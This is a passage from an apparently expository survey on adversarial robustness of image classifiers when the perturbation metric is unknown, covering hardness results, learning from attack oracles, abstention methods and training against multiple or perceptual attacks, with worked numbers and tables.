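The attacker measures the model's accuracy on many genuine samples, then flips feature 1 in all of them and measures again. If the accuracy barely changes, the attacker keeps the flip. Otherwise, the attacker undoes it and marks feature 1 as one the model relies on. The attacker then repeats this for each remaining feature in turn.

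Keeping the harmless flips matters when the model combines several features. Suppose there are seven features, and the model holds keys 1, 2 and 3 and takes a majority vote. Flipping any single feature of a genuine sample changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. But if feature 1 stays flipped, flipping feature 2 reverses the vote, and accuracy drops from 100% to zero. The attacker marks feature 2, undoes that flip, and gets the same result for feature 3. Flipping features 4 to 7 has no effect, because the model lacks the keys to read them.

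At the end of the test, the attacker has a recipe for samples on which only the marked features show the original class, and the model still answers correctly. To attack, the attacker takes a genuine sample of class 0 and changes just the marked features to encryptions of 1. The result follows the recipe for class 1, so the model answers 1. In the example this takes two changes, to features 2 and 3. The attacker then names a metric that protects four of the other five features. (The listing of the attack in the appendix swaps the altered and protected features, but the main text has them the right way round.)

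The formal theorem states that for any tolerance $\gamma > 0$ and a model $C_h$ of at most $n/2 \cdot \ell$ bits, the attacker can achieve

$$\Big|\Pr[C_h(\text{genuine sample of class } b) = b] - \Pr[C_h(\text{altered sample of class } 1-b) = b]\Big| < \gamma$$

The model classifies altered samples almost exactly as it classifies genuine samples of the wrong class, so if it labels 99% of genuine samples correctly, it mislabels about 99% of the altered ones.

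The attack runs in polynomial time, but it would be far too slow to use as written. Small errors in measuring accuracy add up over the features, so with 10,000 features, keeping the total error below 0.1 requires each measurement to be accurate to about two in a million. Under the appendix's rule for the number of samples, that takes roughly $5 \times 10^{18}$ queries, or about 160 years at a billion queries per second. A better-designed attack could need far fewer queries. For example, against a model that always answers from one key, the attacker could flip half the features at once, see whether the answer changes, and keep halving, which finds the feature in about 14 tests.

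### How large is the gap?

Döttling and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $n \approx 10^4$ features, a security parameter $\lambda = 10^3$ that sets the size of each encrypted feature, and keys of $\ell = 10^{10}$ bits. A sample then has about $10^7$ bits, or a little over a megabyte. A model that is robust in one known metric needs a single key of about 1.25 gigabytes.

The paper's introduction states that no classifier smaller than $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ is robust when the metric is chosen after training. This figure doesn't match the rest of the paper. The theorem's bound is $n/2$ times the key size $\ell$, or $5 \times 10^{13}$. The example also lists a parameter $k = n/4$, and $n/4 \cdot \ell$ is $2.5 \times 10^{13}$. The appendix proves the $n/2 \cdot \ell$ bound and doesn't repeat the introduction's figure.

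The exponent in the introduction's lower bound is probably wrong. The bound has the same leading digits as the result for $k = n/4$, and elsewhere in the paper $k$ is the number of features the attacker may alter. A lower bound that is too low is still true, so the error would only understate the result.

| Model | Keys | Size in bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust in one known metric | 1 | $10^{10}$ | 1.25 GB |
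| Too small if the attacker may alter a quarter of the features | up to 2,500 | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 3 TB |
| Too small if the attacker may alter just under half | up to 5,000 | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | 6 TB |
| Holds every key | 10,000 | $10^{14}$ | 12.5 TB |

Not knowing the metric therefore multiplies the necessary size by thousands, not by the 250 that the introduction implies. The factor grows with the number of features, so other parameters could make it arbitrarily large.

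The model must keep a large share of the keys, but it does not need all the training data. Döttling and colleagues are speaking loosely when they conclude that the only viable strategy is essentially to include the entire training data in the model. With their parameters, recovering the keys takes about $10^{11}$ samples, or $10^{18}$ bits of data, and all the keys together take up a ten-thousandth of that. Most of each sample consists of encrypted features, which a defender who has the keys no longer needs.

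### An unknown metric and a metric chosen against the model

In the theorem, the defender doesn't know the metric, and the attacker chooses it after studying the finished model. The second disadvantage causes most of the harm to the defender.

Suppose the attacker may alter a quarter of the 10,000 features, but the choice of which quarter doesn't depend on the model. The defender picks 25 keys at random and trains a model that takes a majority vote. On average, the attacker can alter about six of the 25 features. The chance that the attacker can alter 13 or more, enough to overturn the vote, is about 0.3%. So the model is almost certainly robust in the metric that applies, even if the attacker can query it without limit afterwards. The model's size is a hundredth of the theorem's bound of $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ bits.

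This doesn't contradict the theorem. Some metrics in the class leave all 25 features open, and an attacker who has tested the model can pick one of those metrics. For any single metric, though, a randomly chosen small model will probably suffice. Döttling and colleagues describe the task as robust to random noise.

Human vision does not adapt to a defender's model. If attackers can only make changes that nobody can see under fixed viewing conditions, then the target metric is already settled, though unknown, and the theorem does not directly apply. The theorem fits better where attackers can examine a model before choosing what kind of change to make, perhaps a sticker for one model and a rotation for another.

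The 25-key defence also depends on knowing that all the features are equally informative and that every metric in the class protects three quarters of them. A defender of an image classifier has no comparable guarantee that most of the cues the model uses are safe.

An attacker who can test the model only a few times is in a similar position to one who has to choose the metric blindly. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) studies attackers with a limited number of queries, for tasks in general. It finds that a system is more secure when the learning algorithm produces decision boundaries with higher entropy, meaning ones that are harder to predict. Picking keys at random is a simple way to be unpredictable. But the halving search can find the key of a one-key model in a handful of queries, so only a strict limit on queries would protect it.

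### How far does the result reach?

The task is artificial in a way that affects how much extra space a network needs to prepare for attacks. Every feature fully encodes the class, learning to read one feature doesn't help with reading another, and the knowledge needed to read each one is incompressible by design. In photographs, by contrast, a network that has learned to detect edges can use them to recognise ears, whiskers and paws, so preparing for an attack on one of these cues may take little extra space. The theorem gives no estimate of the extra space needed for such a task, which could be close to zero.

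Earlier hardness results also used tasks built from cryptography. Döttling and colleagues outline one in which the input is a hard puzzle, protected by an error-correcting code, plus one extra bit that gives the class. An ordinary classifier reads the extra bit. If an attacker flips that bit, the classifier has to solve the puzzle, which no efficient program can learn to do. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) contrasts such tasks with its own bound on the difficulty of robust training, which applies to general ReLU classifiers, a standard type of neural network.

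In the puzzle construction, robust classification fails even though everybody knows the metric. The construction of Döttling and colleagues separates the difficulty of the task from the defender's ignorance of the metric. A defender who knows the metric needs only one key and a simple decryption, so any loss when the metric is fixed after training comes from not knowing it in time rather than from the difficulty of the task. This separation is the theorem's main contribution, and it doesn't depend on whether the task resembles anything in practice. It refutes the general claim that if a defender could efficiently protect a model against each metric in a class, then a single efficient model must exist that protects against all of them.

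The metrics are not perceptual either. In a picture, the closest equivalent would be an attacker who may repaint some regions completely but may not change any pixel elsewhere, and people would notice most such changes. The class is also enormous. It contains one metric for every set of protected features of the right size, which comes to about $10^{2440}$ metrics when 7,500 of 10,000 features are protected.

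A defender who could narrow this class would need much less space, even against an attacker who chooses last. If a metric protects three quarters of the features, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that at least half of $m$ randomly chosen keys are open to attack is at most $e^{-m/8}$. With 111 keys, this is below one in a million. So for any list of a million such metrics, some set of 111 keys withstands attack under every one of them. The number of keys grows only with the logarithm of the number of metrics. If anything similar holds for images, research on perception could help defenders by ruling out most candidate metrics, even if it never finds the exact one.

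Some natural classes of metrics are narrow enough that one model can be robust under every metric in the class. Döttling and colleagues cite a training method by Croce and Hein that gives provable robustness in every Lp norm with $p \geq 1$. They also cite an attack by Sharma and Chen that broke the L-infinity defence of Mądry and colleagues by switching to a different norm. Neither result tests the theorem, since nobody has shown that the networks failed for lack of space. A network trained against one norm may fail against another because its training never included the changes that the other norm allows.

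The theorem has probably had less scrutiny than a published result. Döttling and colleagues last revised the preprint in July 2020, a day after posting it, and marked it as under submission. There seems to be little direct follow-up work. The central counting argument is easy to check, but the encryption scheme behind it is more intricate.

The theorem also assumes that the defender cannot change the model once the attacker has chosen the metric. In practice, a defender may notice successful attacks and retrain. The harm is then the number of attacks that succeed before the model is good enough. Montasser and colleagues prove limits on that number without assuming anything about the perturbation set.

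## Can a defender learn robustness from attacks without a description of the metric?

A defender who cannot write down the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$ can learn about it from attacks, because each successful attack reveals one member of the set. Montasser and colleagues study how much a defender can learn this way with labelled examples and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate two-label classifiers, but no other information about $\mathcal{U}$. In most of their results, they assume that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is perfectly robust. Their defender can keep changing the model as attacks come in, unlike the defender in the theorem of Döttling and colleagues.

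### Two measures of a class of classifiers

The VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. It governs how many random examples a learner needs when nobody alters the inputs.

The Littlestone dimension $L$ is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make. The learner receives inputs one at a time, guesses each label and then sees the correct one. The adversary chooses both the inputs and the correct labels, but at least one classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ must fit all the labels.

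The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains the thresholds on $N$ positions in a row, which label every position up to some point "left" and every later one "right". The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold labels one position "right" and a later one "left". The Littlestone dimension is about $\log_2 N$. An adversary can force about that many mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the guess wrong. A learner who guesses with the majority of the remaining thresholds makes no more than about that many, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For a million positions, this is about 20 mistakes. On the real line, the adversary can keep halving the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, though the VC dimension is still 1.

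### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues use a perfect attack oracle, which finds a successful attack on an example or confirms that there is none, in a procedure they call CycleRobust:

1. Start with the classifier that an online learner (one that learns from its mistakes, as above) proposes before seeing any data.
2. Go through the training examples in order and ask the oracle about each one.
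3. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, give the altered input and its original label to the online learner, which updates the classifier.
4. Repeat the pass until the oracle finds no attack on any example.

Suppose there are 16 positions and two training examples, position 1 ("left") and position 16 ("right"). The attacker can move the left example as far as position 11 and the right one as far as position 12, but the defender doesn't know these limits. Fifteen thresholds fit the two examples, and the learner starts with the middle one, after position 8. The oracle moves the left example to position 9, which the classifier labels "right". The learner then puts the threshold after position 12, and the oracle moves the right example to 12, which the classifier labels "left". The learner next puts the threshold after position 10, and on the second pass the oracle moves the left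 example to 11, which is again mislabeled. The learner moves the threshold to after position 11, and the third pass finds no successful attack. The learner has found the only robust threshold after three mistakes and six queries.

The procedure has to stop because the perfectly robust classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ gives every altered input its original label, so the online learner can make at most $L$ mistakes. Every pass except the last contains a mistake, so $m$ examples require at most $(L+1)m$ queries.

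The final classifier also has to work on new examples. It depends only on the examples that led to a correction, of which there are at most $L$. Running the procedure on those alone would give the same result, provided that the oracle answers consistently and the learner changes its classifier only after mistakes. All the other examples therefore serve as a test that the classifier has passed. From this, Montasser and colleagues derive that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

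$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(\hat{h}) \le \frac{2}{m-2L}\left(L \ln 4 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The number of examples thus grows in proportion to $L$, and the number of queries in proportion to $L^2$.

A more elaborate algorithm in the paper needs a number of examples that depends on the VC dimension and a related measure but not on $L$. The number of queries it makes is exponential in those measures and still proportional to $L$. Some dependence on $L$ is unavoidable. For thresholds, any defender needs at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ queries, even one who knows exactly how the unaltered examples are distributed, because the defender can learn where the attacker's two ranges meet only from the oracle's answers. For an arbitrary class, the proven minimum is much lower, on the order of $\log\log L$, but it is still infinite when $L$ is. A class is therefore learnable from a perfect attack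 oracle, whatever the perturbation set, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

The dependence on $L$ arises only because the defender does not know the set $\mathcal{U}$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that when the defender knows $\mathcal{U}$, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also aims to reduce the number of examples, and lists unknown perturbations as one use for more efficient robust learners. For thresholds with a known set, the number of examples needed does not grow with $N$.

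For neural networks, the bounds are finite but far too large to use. A network stored in $b$ bits is one of at most $2^b$ classifiers, so by the halving argument its class has a Littlestone dimension of at most $b$. With ten million 32-bit weights, this limit is 320 million. For a robust error of 1%, the formula gives a sample size of about 90 billion, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The true Littlestone dimension could be much smaller, but the halving learner would still have to keep track of every network that fits the data. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

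### Attackers that miss things

Real attack programs can miss an attack that exists. Suppose the defender has such a program, which may use randomness and inspect the classifier but does not learn or change over time. The defender runs it on one fresh example after another and updates the classifier after each successful attack. Since there can be at most $L$ updates, some classifier eventually survives a long run of attacks, and the defender keeps that one.

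If the program fools a classifier on more than a share $\epsilon$ of examples, the classifier withstands $s$ attacks in a row with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon s}$. A long run of failed attacks is therefore good evidence that this program rarely fools the classifier, but a stronger attack on the same perturbation set may still succeed often. Even so, the guarantee is more than anyone has proved for ordinary adversarial training. Montasser and colleagues note that nobody knows whether such training makes a network robust to future attacks by the same program used in training, and that experiments on deep networks suggest it often doesn't.

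The third form of access is a live attacker, who attacks the classifier while it is in use. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input and its true label and can update the classifier. The attacker then succeeds at most $L$ times, for any perturbation set and even if the attacker keeps changing methods.

The table applies these results to thresholds on a million positions, with $L = 20$ and, where they apply, an error and a failure probability of 1% each. The numbers are upper bounds worked out from the proofs.

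| Access to attacks | Examples | Queries | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 6,500 | 137,000 | At most 1% of new examples have any allowed change that fools the classifier |
| Imperfect, unchanging attacker | 16,000 | 16,000 | This attacker fools the classifier on at most 1% of new examples |
| Live attacker | None required in advance | None | At most 20 successful attacks in total |

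For thresholds, the bound on live attacks is close to the best possible, because for any learner some attacker can succeed about 10 times. For other classes, Montasser and colleagues' lower and upper bounds are far apart. If $L$ is 65,536, they prove only that some attacker can succeed about twice, while their upper bound is 65,536 successes. They also leave open whether more unaltered data would help with these classes.

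The bound also doesn't determine when the attacks come. Twenty successful attacks could be spread over ten years, and the defender would never know whether the last one had happened. Each success improves the classifier only if the defender notices it and obtains the right label.

### Who would answer the queries?

Montasser and colleagues concede that a defender can only approximate a perfect oracle for imperceptible changes, since nobody can program one without defining those changes first.

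One way to approximate the oracle would be to have a program search for altered pictures that fool the classifier and have people judge whether they can see the change. At the pace of the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, each comparison would take about four seconds, including the answer. Roughly 20 answers per pair are enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from guessing, so each pair would take about 80 seconds of people's time. If people judge one candidate per query, the 137,000 queries in the table would take about 3,000 hours.

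Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would need more human judging. A hundred passes over 50,000 pictures produce five million altered pictures, which people would need about 110,000 hours to judge. At 15 dollars an hour, that costs 1.7 million dollars, which a large company could afford. If people notice the change in nine out of ten candidates and the program has to search again each time, the cost rises tenfold.

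Paying people to judge pictures can't provide the oracle's other answer, though, that no imperceptible change fools the classifier. To confirm that, they would have to judge every altered picture that fools it, and they can only judge the ones the program finds. If the program searches only for small pixel changes, they never see a slight rotation. A program with human judges is therefore an imperfect attacker, and the guarantee covers only that attacker. The attacker may also change over time, because the judges get tired and may learn what to look for.

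People are also poorly suited to finding imperceptible attacks, because they cannot see the changes they would be making. They are better at finding visible ones. In the MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, edits made by hand at the larger L-infinity limit changed the label far more often than the program's edits did. Those edits changed how people classified the images, not how networks did, but people can also fool automated systems, as illegal streamers do when they get past copyright filters.

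Label-preserving changes are also easier to judge, because one or two people can usually say whether a picture still shows a cat without seeing the original. With a live attacker, the defender needs only these judgments from people.

A defender might instead train a distance on a limited number of human judgements and use it for the remaining queries. The search would then also find inputs for which the distance is wrong, as Ghildyal and Liu's attacks on LPIPS suggest, so people would still have to check some of the answers.

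### Learning the set from examples of changes

Wong and Kolter train the generator of a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of original and altered pictures instead of attacks. During training, one network compresses the difference between the two pictures into a short code, and the generator learns to rebuild the altered picture from the original and the code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a known bell-shaped distribution, so most real changes should correspond to codes inside a ball of moderate size.

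A program can search this ball for the code that does the most damage to the classifier, just as it would search an L-infinity ball, so a defender can use the learned set to generate the attacks needed for training. Wong and Kolter prove that if the autoencoder fits its training pairs well, the learned set contains a close approximation of each altered picture in those pairs.

In their tests, the average approximation error was 0.005 for common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and fog, and 0.006 for changes in lighting. If these are mean squared errors on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 18 to 20 levels out of 255. That accuracy may be enough for training against fog, but it is too coarse for imperceptible changes, where the limit is often 8 levels.

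Containing the real changes isn't enough either, since the set of all pictures also contains them. Wong and Kolter add a second requirement, that the program should have a high probability of producing the real changes when it draws codes at random. This discourages a set full of irrelevant pictures, but it doesn't rule out a few bad ones, which an attack program searches for. The pairs also record changes that occurred without an attacker. A defender could collect pairs of pictures that people failed to tell apart, but would first have to choose which pairs to show them, and could easily leave out the kind of change an attacker would use.

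### When the defender knows the family of sets

It is pessimistic to assume that the defender knows nothing about $\mathcal{U}$. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes instead that the defender knows a family of perturbation sets but not which one the attacker will use.

The easiest families are nested, like balls in one metric with an unknown radius. Suppose the training examples are the points $-3$ ("left") and $3$ ("right") on the real line, and the attacker can move each by up to an unknown distance $r$. If some threshold is perfectly robust, $r$ can't exceed 3, and a threshold at 0 withstands every smaller value. In general, the defender finds the largest perturbation set in the family against which some classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, and trains against that set. Lechner and colleagues prove that this works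 for every class with a finite VC dimension, without the defender seeing any attacks. Thresholds on the real line are such a class, although their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

This result helps with one difficulty in defining imperceptible change, which is choosing a cut-off on the psychometric function. Any change that people notice less than 60% of the time is also one they notice less than 75% of the time, so different cut-offs give nested sets. A defender with an accurate model of visibility would not need to know the right cut-off. An unknown viewing distance is harder to handle. Moving closer reveals fine patterns but can make very coarse ones less visible, so the sets for different distances need not be nested.

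The method works only if a perfectly robust classifier is available, and nobody has found one for photographs. Lechner and colleagues show that without one, examples alone may not be enough, even for nested sets. The defender has to give up on some examples, and the right ones to give up depend on the true radius. A perfect attack oracle solves this, because the defender can use its answers to search for the right member of the family.

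An oracle also helps if the family combines several nested families, such as L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity balls of unknown radius. The defender trains one classifier for each norm and uses the oracle to combine them into a single robust classifier. With $k$ nested families, the overhead grows mainly with the logarithm of $k$. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) finds a similar logarithmic dependence for a learner who receives examples one at a time and knows only a finite list of possible sets. Neither result applies if the defender's list omits the true set.

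For some simple families, even a perfect oracle is not enough. In the earlier example with points at $-3$ and $3$, suppose the attacker can move the left one by up to $a$ and the right one by up to $b$, where $a + b = 6$. The two ranges meet at a single point, and only a threshold exactly there is robust. Each answer from the oracle narrows the search, but no finite number of answers is certain to locate a point on the real line.

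The difficulty disappears if the ranges leave a gap. A halving search finds a gap of width $g$ after at most about $\log_2(6/g)$ mistakes, which is 10 for a gap of 0.006. So an infinite Littlestone dimension is less of an obstacle when there is a gap between the classes. Research on learning with tolerance, which *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) continues, builds in a gap of this kind. The learner has to withstand one perturbation set, but only has to do as well as the best classifier for a slightly larger set.

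### Refusing to answer

The classifier could also refuse to label suspicious inputs. Lechner and colleagues count a refusal as an error only when the input is unaltered. In the example with two unknown distances, the classifier can answer "left" up to $-3$ and "right" from $3$, and refuse everything in between. It doesn't need to learn from attacks and never gives a wrong answer, but it refuses every input that the attacker has moved towards the other class.

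The same idea works against all perturbation sets at once. The classifier answers only when every member of $\mathcal{H}$ that fits the training data gives the same label. The perfectly robust member is among them, so any label they all give is correct, even on an altered input. Lechner and colleagues prove that the classifier rarely refuses to answer on unaltered inputs if these members disagree only on a small region. Neural networks probably violate this condition, because many different networks fit the same training pictures and disagree widely elsewhere.

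Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the perturbation set and let the attacker submit any inputs. They judge each answer by the true class of the submitted input. This avoids the problem of the cat replaced by a dog, because "dog" is then the correct answer. But they need a batch of unlabelled test inputs before the classifier answers. Otherwise the attacker could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it repeatedly.

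Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier $h$. The attacker may study $h$ before choosing the test inputs. Rejectron then looks for another classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. The defender therefore decides what to reject after seeing the attacker's inputs.

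Given $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, Rejectron mislabels at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the test inputs and rejects at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of ordinary inputs, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which only has to be finite. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the bound is about 1%, compared with 0.01% for ordinary learning, where the error shrinks like $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general.

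No comparable limit applies to the rejection of attacked inputs. If 30% of the inputs come from an attacker, Rejectron may have to reject all of them, along with about 1% of the rest. This is acceptable for a content filter that passes rejected pictures to a moderator. But a self-driving car can't reject an image of a stop sign, or wait to collect a batch of inputs before classifying it.

Later work by Yu and Blanchard, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), handles inputs one at a time. An attacker inserts any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for refusing ordinary inputs, but not for refusing inserted ones. Earlier research had solved this problem for every class with a finite VC dimension if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard remove this condition for attackers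 who fix their inputs in advance. Against attackers who adapt, they give similar guarantees for linear classifiers and some other structured classes.

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can make considerably more errors. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs a class with VC dimension 1 for which such a learner's total errors after $T$ inputs must grow at least like $\sqrt{T}$, whereas a learner that knows the distribution can keep them to the order of $\log T$. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 errors instead of 14 after a million inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) extends the lower bound to classes with larger VC dimensions.

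## How well does training against one kind of change protect against others?

Learners with proven guarantees are mostly too slow for image networks, so defenders train on changes they can generate and hope that the protection carries over to others. An early test of this hope used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which withstands most L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Their laboratory had invited outsiders to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ignored the limit and looked for changes with a small L1 norm, which is the sum of the changes to all the pixels. Their attack, EAD, searches for an altered digit $x$ that minimises

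$$c \cdot f(x,t) + \beta\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the original digit, and $f$ falls as the network's score for a wrong class $t$ rises relative to the other classes' scores, until $t$ leads by a chosen margin. The constants $c$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. The L1 term penalizes large changes to a few pixels less than small changes to every pixel. Training under an L-infinity limit leaves out those large changes to a few pixels.

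Sharma and Chen computed the changes against three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one. With a medium margin, 94.5% of the altered digits fooled it, at an average L1 size of 34. The L-infinity attack that Mądry and colleagues had used in training needed a budget of 0.8 to fool the network almost every time, and its changes then had an average L1 size of 270.

An L1 size of 34 is equivalent to turning about 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Sharif and colleagues edited about as many pixels when they changed which digit people read, so the size alone does not show that EAD's digits kept their label. Sharma and Chen judged by eye that the distortion was minimal, and the main examples they show come from a weaker setting that fooled the network only 40% of the time.

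A larger L-infinity budget would not have helped the defender. With a budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at budgets from 0.4 upwards, its accuracy fell to 10 or 11%, which is what a network scores by giving every digit the same label. (At 0.4 the training method was probably to blame, since a network from 2019 has a proof of robustness at that budget.)

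Laidlaw and colleagues found the same weakness in photographs. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks, each against a different attack, and tested every network on all four attacks. The spatial attack displaces pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack shifts the colours of the whole picture. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Trained on | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union |
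|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures only | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Protection carries over in some directions. Training on L-infinity changes gave 54.5% accuracy under recolouring, but training on recolouring gave only 8.5% under L-infinity changes, plausibly because recolouring treats all pixels of one colour alike, which leaves the attacker far fewer choices. Neither kind of training helped much against spatial changes, which displace pixels. The L-infinity network's union accuracy is lower than its 4.8% accuracy on spatial changes, because other attacks fool it on some of the pictures it classifies correctly under the spatial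 attack.

### Training on an approximation of what people see

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the Lp ball with all the pictures within a certain LPIPS distance of the original. If LPIPS were the target metric, a defender using this method would be training on the right set of perturbations.

The difficulty lies in the attack that has to run inside the training loop. With an L-infinity limit, a program pulls a picture back into the ball by clipping each pixel value. A neural network defines the LPIPS ball, whose shape is irregular, and no simple formula gives the nearest allowed picture. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore move the limit into the quantity that the attack maximises:

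$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, \tilde{x}) - \epsilon\big)$$

The first term measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class leads the correct one. The second is zero while the altered picture $\tilde{x}$ stays within the limit $\epsilon$ and grows in proportion to any excess beyond it. The full attack, LPA, searches for a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$, then brings the result back within the limit. Training uses Fast-LPA, which needs less computation because it skips both steps. Its pictures therefore sometimes exceed the limit, which does little harm in training but would invalidate a test.

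The defender also has to choose a network for computing LPIPS. It can be a separate network, such as AlexNet, or the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training. The table gives results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for five attacks (the four above and changes to JPEG compression values) and for LPA.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Union of five attacks | LPA |
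|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures only | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training achieved more than twice the union accuracy of L2 training, although it used none of the five attacks. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13 to 17 percentage points, about as much as L2 training did.

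Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by measuring the attacks. Changes that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp sizes, so one LPIPS budget can cover all five attacks, while an L-infinity budget large enough to do so would ruin the training. They also found that nearly every picture vulnerable to the L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to LPA. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS attack is the strongest in the comparison and contains a large part of the others. The perturbation set used in training therefore already covered much of what the five nominally new attacks do. This makes the experiment good evidence for choosing a broad perturbation set, but weaker evidence about protection against changes outside that set.

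The 2.4% accuracy under LPA is a more serious problem. At this LPIPS bound, viewers had reported only 27% of LPA's changes. If that rate carries over to this network, LPA fooled it on at least 70% of the test pictures with changes that a viewer would not report.

Much of this failure happens inside the set used for training, so a poor metric cannot fully explain it. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with AlexNet-based LPIPS changes of up to 1 had only 9.8% accuracy under LPA with a bound of 0.5. Fast-LPA, the attack used in training, presumably misses many changes that the full attack finds. Even with the exact target metric, a defender would still need a training attack strong enough to find the changes that fool the network.

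### Training on several attacks at once

A defender with a list of possible attacks can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed two ways of doing this for a set $K$ of known attacks. In the notation of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, where $P(x,y)$ is the altered picture that attack $P$ produces, the losses for one example are

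$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} \ell(h(P(x,y)), y), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_{P \in K} \ell(h(P(x,y)), y)$$

Maini and colleagues (2020) also trained networks to withstand changes drawn from unions of Lp balls. Both losses require running every attack on every picture, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. A variant that needs less computation picks one attack at random for each batch of pictures.

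Laidlaw and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of the four attacks gave a union accuracy of 21.4%, training on the average loss gave 14.7%, and training on a randomly chosen attack gave 0.7%. Perceptual training with AlexNet gave 27.8% in about a quarter of the time the first two methods took, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the worst-attack network. Training on four attacks also lowered robustness to some of them. The worst-attack network had 25.7% accuracy under L-infinity changes, about half of what L-infinity training alone achieves.

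These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a different network on the same four kinds of attack, with an L2 budget of 0.5 instead of 1. Choosing attacks at random gave a union accuracy of 30.8% after 13 hours of training. That is slightly more than the 30.4% from training on the average loss for 52 hours, and not far below the 37.4% from training on the worst-attack loss for 61 hours.

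Even if a defender trains against a longer list of attacks, an attacker can still use one that isn't on it. Laidlaw and colleagues' network trained against the worst attack on a list was only 1.1% accurate under LPA, which wasn't on the list.

A defender can also assign probabilities to the possible attacks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker by a distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over altered inputs, which can mix several attacks with randomly drawn settings. Their model then learns from the average probability of the correct label:

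$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x, \theta}\big[p(y \mid x', \theta)\big]$$

They report that this kind of training can protect against types of attack absent from the distribution. But a loss based on the average probability can be low even when the model fails badly under one attack. Suppose ten attacks are equally likely, and the model is certain of the correct label under nine of them but gives it a probability of 0.001 under the tenth. The average probability is 0.9, so the logarithmic loss is only 0.11. Averaging the ten losses instead would give 0.69, and the worst-attack loss would be 6.9. If the attacker can choose the attack, only the worst-attack loss reflects the danger.

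### Guarantees for every Lp norm

Croce and Hein proposed a method in 2020 for proving robustness in every Lp norm with $p \geq 1$. It needs guarantees only for L1 and L-infinity, because these imply guarantees for all the norms between them.

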